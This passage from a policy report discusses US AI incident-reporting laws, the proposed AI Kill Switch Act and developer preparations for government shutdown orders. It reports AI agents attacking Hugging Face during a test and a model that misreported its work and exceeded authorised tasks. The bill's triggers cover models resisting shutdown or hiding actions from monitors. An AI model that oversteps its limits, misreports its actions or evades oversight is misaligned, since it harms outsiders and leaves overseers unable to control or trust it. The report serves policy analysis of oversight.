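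It is doubtful that either event would have qualified. Neither is known to have caused death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth definition might apply if an agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but officials would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could object that the Hugging Face attack began in a test, though a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer.

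The Hugging Face attack also shows that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. OpenAI had released Sol two days before the attack, but it could have run the same kind of test weeks before the release, and a transparency report published at launch would have come too late. The state laws partly cover this case, because their incident deadlines also apply before release and large developers must normally summarise the risks from internal use of their models every three months.

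Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI notice both incidents sooner, but a shorter deadline would not have. The state laws leave most of the design of that monitoring to the developer. They require large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling incidents, but set no standard for how quickly a company should detect what its agents are doing.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

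The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Commerce would have to set a faster schedule for imminent or continuing dangers. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 25 June, while Claude Fable 5 was offline.

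The bill's main advantage over the state laws is that developers would have to report dangerous capabilities before anyone was hurt. These include a model's ability to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure or help someone build a biological weapon. Developers would also have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal its weights, and near misses in which luck prevented serious harm. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the rules covered.

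If the bill had been in force in the spring, Anthropic would probably have had to report Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within a week of recognising them, even though it did not plan a general release. The Hugging Face attack would fit the bill's definition better than those in the state laws, because the bill lists unauthorised access to computer systems as an example. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but not if the model is already in public use, as Sol was. OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 July.

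Moran's bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This limit is presumably meant to encourage candour. Officials could still use the reports to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. These provisions could conflict in a case like Fable 5, where an export-control letter would both regulate the developer and, in the government's view, prevent a national-security risk. Anthropic and the Commerce Department would probably disagree about which provision applied.

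The Commerce Department could fine a developer up to $2 million a day for failing to report, and would have to tell congressional leaders about urgent dangers within 48 hours of receiving a report. The bill gives the department no power to stop a model. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the bill in July as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no amendments.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a weaker House proposal that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by barring developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department. This requirement would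 give testers the guaranteed access that the August 2026 framework lacks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. The draft Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system through an API or another hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only publishes a model's weights would probably fall outside the bill.

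Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a similar range of responses in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections".

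The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The head of CISA would carry out the process, and the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and it can take any of these forms:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
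- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check that confirmation. After a hearing, a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million for each day of violation. If it ignored an order for 18 days, the length of the June restriction on Fable 5, it could owe up to $360 million.

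A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is a clearer route than Anthropic had in June, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the court to rule.

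The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the attack might not meet the bill's trigger because it came from a test. Officials could argue that the agents left the structured test once they attacked an outside company, but OpenAI could reply that the whole episode began as a test. The posted draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its agents, which may explain why the wording fits the incident poorly. Either way, an order issued on 20 July would have come a week after the attack ended.

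### Whether the bill would have covered Fable 5

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order. Officials worried about Amazon's jailbreak and misuse by foreign militaries. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden its abilities from a monitor or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

The bill's definition of loss of control includes behaviour contrary to the developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. A government lawyer could argue that a jailbreak qualifies, because the model does something its developer told it not to do. But the model does so because a person asked, so this reading would make almost any serious jailbreak a loss of control. Amazon's work also looks like testing, which the bill excludes.

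Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident had occurred, whereas Lutnick acted in June to prevent future misuse. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend an account that might break the law or the terms of service, but it doesn't let the Secretary order the whole model suspended because of such a risk.

Congress could add a trigger for misuse, such as a confirmed universal jailbreak that gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. This would cover the case officials feared in June and require them to compare the model with existing tools. Under the current draft, officials would have to rely on export controls or another existing emergency power when the danger comes from people misusing a model rather than from the model itself.

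### The risk of a mandatory shutdown mechanism

A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model is also a target for attackers. Someone who gained control of it, or forged a convincing government order, could cut off hospitals, banks and software teams at once. Access systems required by law have created similar weaknesses before. In 2024, hackers linked to China reportedly broke into systems that American telephone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

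The draft deals with some of this risk. Companies would keep the shutdown controls and officials would send them orders, so the draft doesn't require a remote switch in a government office. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup. The added technical risk may be modest, since developers of hosted models can already shut off access, as Anthropic did within five hours in June. But the draft doesn't specify how a company should authenticate an order or protect its shutdown controls, and CISA's standards for shutting models down would be voluntary.

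The sponsors argue mainly that the government needs a dependable process before a worse incident happens. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls for "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, while Moran says that AI should keep advancing. Clear authority would have helped in June, when officials had to stretch export law to reach a hosted service, but the shutdown mechanism would still need to be secured.

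*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. The official record, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists it as introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu could reintroduce it in the new Democratic-controlled Congress, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

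### Federal pre-emption

Companies may also face a dispute over whether states can regulate frontier AI at all. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Federal law can displace state law (pre-emption), but this normally requires Congress to pass a conflicting or overriding statute, or an agency to act with valid authority from Congress.

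Supporters of a single federal rule argue that developers release the same model nationwide and shouldn't have to follow 50 procedures in an emergency. The three laws, though similar, already set different deadlines and require reports to different offices. The Illinois General Assembly accepted a version of this argument within the state when it barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

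States reply that somebody has to set binding rules while Congress has set none. All three laws also leave room for a federal system by letting developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules through a designated federal standard that is at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also expects equivalent federal rules on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits.

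Moran's reporting bill would not easily meet these conditions. Its seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and the bill requires no independent audits. Neither his bill nor the posted draft of the Kill Switch Act contains a general clause overriding state safety laws, so developers could have to report the same incident to Commerce, Homeland Security and three states.

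The states have no power to stop a dangerous model, but their laws are the only American ones that require developers to report serious frontier AI incidents to a government office, either now or from January. If Congress overrode these laws without passing a replacement, officials would have to rely on voluntary reports and requests such as the one the Super Intelligence Force made in October.

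## What developers must prepare before releasing a flagship model

US law requires few of the preparations that would help a developer through a week like the one in June 2026. Some companies have adopted some of them voluntarily, and law firms and evaluators recommend others. The preparations are meant to find serious flaws before a launch and to make sure that any later restriction is no broader than necessary.

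### Access and evidence before the launch

Outside testers need both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Safeguards tend to reach testers late. If a developer finishes them last, testers have the least time with the part most likely to fail in public. UK AISI, for example, had only a short time with the final cyber safeguards of Fable 5, and Anthropic had spent the month before the launch moving staff from other teams to double the number working on them.

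A developer also needs to know how its model compares with tools that attackers already have. Anthropic did not publish its retest of other models until 18 days after the June order. Before launch, a developer could run a set of cyber tasks on its previous model, its rivals' models and the best open-weight models, and record how often each model succeeds. If someone later reported a jailbreak, staff would only have to add the reported task. The results would be more credible if CAISI had the same tasks and could repeat the tests.

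*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) advises developers to assess their models' cyber abilities themselves, consider which staff need security clearances for the classified tests, and plan how they will protect trade secrets during a review. It also suggests allowing for up to 30 days of government access in the launch schedule.

### A launch with and without a 30-day review

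How much those 30 days delay a launch depends on when they start. Suppose a developer has a release candidate, a version it would be willing to launch, on day 0. It runs final tests for 14 days, then gives selected partners access for 14 days before releasing the model to the public.

| | No review | Review after the developer's tests | Review alongside the tests | Review starts on an earlier version |
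|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | Never | Day 14 | Day 0 | 16 days before day 0 |
| Partners get access | Day 14 | Day 44 | Day 30 | Day 14 |
| Public launch | Day 28 | Day 58 | Day 44 | Day 28 |
| Delay | None | 30 days | 16 days | None |

Starting early avoids any delay, but testers spend 16 of their 30 days on a version that will change. They would have to repeat the most important tests on the release candidate, especially the safeguard tests.

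The schedule also needs spare time to fix serious flaws found in testing. If testers working alongside the developer report such a flaw on day 25, and it takes ten days to fix and four to retest, partners get the model on day 39 and the public on day 53. A developer that had promised its customers a launch by day 55 would still be on time, but one that had promised day 44 would be tempted to launch with the flaw. In California, the developer would probably also have to publish its transparency report when the partners got access, two weeks before the public launch.

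### Staged access and identity checks

A developer that stages its release, as with GPT-5.6, limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw and knows which organisations have the model. But this would not have been enough in June, because the order also covered those organisations' foreign employees. To comply with such an order without shutting everyone out, a developer has to know which individual users it covers.

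To prepare for a government order restricting foreign nationals' access to a model, a developer could ask users before launch to prove that they are US citizens or permanent residents, and record the result on each account. Businesses that build products on the model would have to check their own users and pass the result along with each request, because the developer has no direct contact with them. The developer would also need a way to send everyone else to an older model, and would need similar controls on its own staff's access. Verified users could then keep using the model if an order arrived.

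These checks would greatly reduce users' privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their politics, and if the developer also held their passports, one breach could expose all of it. Dissidents, journalists' sources and others with good reasons to use a pseudonym would have to give it up or lose access. An outside company could do the check and tell the developer only whether the user passed. This would keep the documents off the developer's servers, but the outside company would still have to handle them.

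Some eligible people would lose access too, because they lacked the right papers or the system made a mistake. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of 100 million eligible users, a million people would be shut out. After the June shutdown, the law firm Steptoe warned that global firms might have to base employees' access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

A developer could make the check optional. Users who wanted uninterrupted service could verify themselves, while those who stayed anonymous would risk a sudden downgrade. This seems the most reasonable compromise. Requiring checks only for advanced cyber functions would be even less intrusive, but it would not have kept Fable 5 online, because the June order covered the whole model.

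Verifying users' citizenship helps a developer comply with an order more than it reduces the danger that prompted the order, because a foreign intelligence officer can recruit an American with a valid passport. Verification could also make orders more frequent, because officials may be quicker to impose a restriction that falls almost entirely on foreign customers and leaves American voters and companies unaffected.

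### People whom officials can reach

On 12 June, officials wanted to speak to Dario Amodei himself, although Anthropic reportedly offered them other executives. A contact list has limited use unless officials accept that the people on it can make the decision. A developer could give two or three executives written authority to pause a model and introduce them to officials before the launch. From January 2027, large developers will have to give state regulators in New York and Illinois the names of three contacts.

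### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic made four commitments about its work with the US government.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release; Anthropic staff to help the testers | Hard to check, because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations |
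| Information sharing | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards to test, and early copies of its threat reports | CAISI tested the replacement safeguards for Fable 5 in June; later exchanges would normally be confidential |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power and expertise in attacking models | Anthropic gave no amounts or dates to check against |
| A common industry standard | Work with officials and competitors on voluntary security and evaluation rules | Draft severity scale in July; a similar industry framework in November |

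The fourth commitment has produced the most visible results. The first would matter most before a launch, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier enough to qualify. It also set no minimum testing period, so a company could keep all four commitments and still give testers too little time.

Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opening a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. The announcement doesn't give the team's start date or response time. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Because confirmation must come first, a team that could receive reports overnight but not test them would save little time.

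### Fixing a flaw while the model stays online

Training and testing a new classifier may take longer than officials are willing to wait. In the meantime, a developer can widen the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Users would see more refusals for a few days, but the developer could narrow the margin once it had a precise fix. In June, an offer to block nearly all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 over the weekend might have given both sides an alternative to a shutdown. It would not have addressed the government's broader concern about foreign military use.

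An older model can take over when a classifier blocks a request to a new one, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5. It could also replace the new model after a complete withdrawal, if the developer has enough computing power to serve everyone that way. But software built around one model may work badly with another, so businesses would need to test the substitute beforehand and decide whether to switch to it automatically.

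The cloud companies that resell the model also need to take part. A developer could agree with each reseller on who may order a shutdown, how to confirm that the order is genuine and how long the shutdown should take, and then rehearse one. The resellers would also need to be able to apply any partial restriction the developer imposes. If a reseller could only turn the model on or off for everyone, its customers would lose access even when the developer's own users kept it.

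### Customers' exposure to a sudden shutdown

Steptoe concluded from the June order that businesses should not let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. A company needs a second model that it has already tested on its own work, and instructions and data that it can transfer to it. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June, because the order left Anthropic's other models running. It would not help if an order covered everything the developer sold.

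To have a backup, customers must test two systems and perhaps buy two contracts. Large firms can do this more easily than small ones such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order. Developers can reduce the burden by giving notice where they can and keeping older models available for longer.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to employees' access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can examine its training records and how it uses its models internally, as well as the finished product.

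Anthropic went further in its first agreements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

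In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. The staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

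Contact with employees is also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support that conclusion.

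Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

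The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers all internal use.

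Embedded evaluators would have helped less with the problem in June, when outside users got past the safeguards of a released product. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on training and internal use. The evaluators also do not necessarily report to officials. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An embedded team could reduce the need for government orders if the developer and the government agreed beforehand that the team would check serious jailbreak reports and tell them both what it found.

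### When developers hold back their own models

A developer can also stop its own launch. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

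The hold shows that a leading company will sometimes delay a launch over a safety problem. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to delay. Companies have less incentive to do so when a model works well for paying customers but endangers other people. They have even less incentive to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview to the public in April, but did not withdraw Fable 5 in June until it received an order.

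State officials have not treated voluntary holds as enough. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In November, California sued the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these accusations, but they suggest that a developer's restraint reduces the demand for orders only if outsiders can verify it.

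### Open-weight models

Most of the measures for hosted models become useless once a developer publishes the weights. The developer can't verify users, update their copies or move them to an older model, and deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have. Safety classifiers that run separately on the developer's servers don't come with the weights, and users can remove trained refusals by training the model further.

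Intervention therefore has to come before the developer publishes the weights. Testers need to examine a version of the model with its refusals trained away, since an attacker could make the same change. The developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for some weeks first, while it can still switch the model off. This delays the benefits of open weights, including running the model privately and studying it closely, and a few weeks of use may not reveal every danger.

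The difference affects competition. Developers of hosted models may have to pay for reviews, identity checks and emergency staff, and their customers risk losing the service overnight. A business that has downloaded a model can keep it as a backup that no government can switch off remotely. If US officials often restricted hosted models, they would push some customers toward open-weight models, including those from Chinese developers, over whom Washington has little influence.

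The advantage of open-weight models has limits. A business that runs its own copy pays for the computers and security, and doesn't get automatic fixes when someone finds a flaw. Many customers will also accept some risk of interruption to use a better hosted model. But where an open-weight model is nearly as good, strict treatment of hosted models could push customers toward it and leave the public with fewer safeguards overall.

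### Openness, concealment and favouritism

The June order gave developers reasons both to cooperate with the government and to stay quiet about flaws in their models. Fear of a similar order probably helped persuade OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. That fear is less likely to make a developer disclose a flaw found after launch, when nobody else may know about it. Reporting the flaw could bring a shutdown, and US law generally doesn't require a company to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

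A developer may expect to lose less by hiding a flaw than by reporting it. Suppose a developer loses 100 units in a shutdown, and reporting a flaw carries a 30% chance of one. The expected loss from reporting is 30. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that somebody else finds the flaw, and the shutdown and lost trust then bring a loss of 120. The expected loss from silence is only 24. If a published threshold and a fixed repair period cut the chance of a shutdown after a prompt report to 10%, the expected loss from reporting falls to 10, and reporting becomes the better choice.

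The government could also make it riskier for developers to stay silent about flaws by protecting employees and outside researchers who report them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the firings could discourage warnings, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

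Competitors also have mixed motives. They can find jailbreaks in each other's models, and they gain customers when a rival goes offline. Their reports may be accurate, but they may report flaws to officials more often when the model belongs to a rival. Officials can also favour some companies, for example by demanding that one withdraw its model while quietly giving another time to fix the problem. Without a published standard, a developer that suspects favouritism has little to compare its case with, and may decide that good relations with the White House protect it better than good safeguards.
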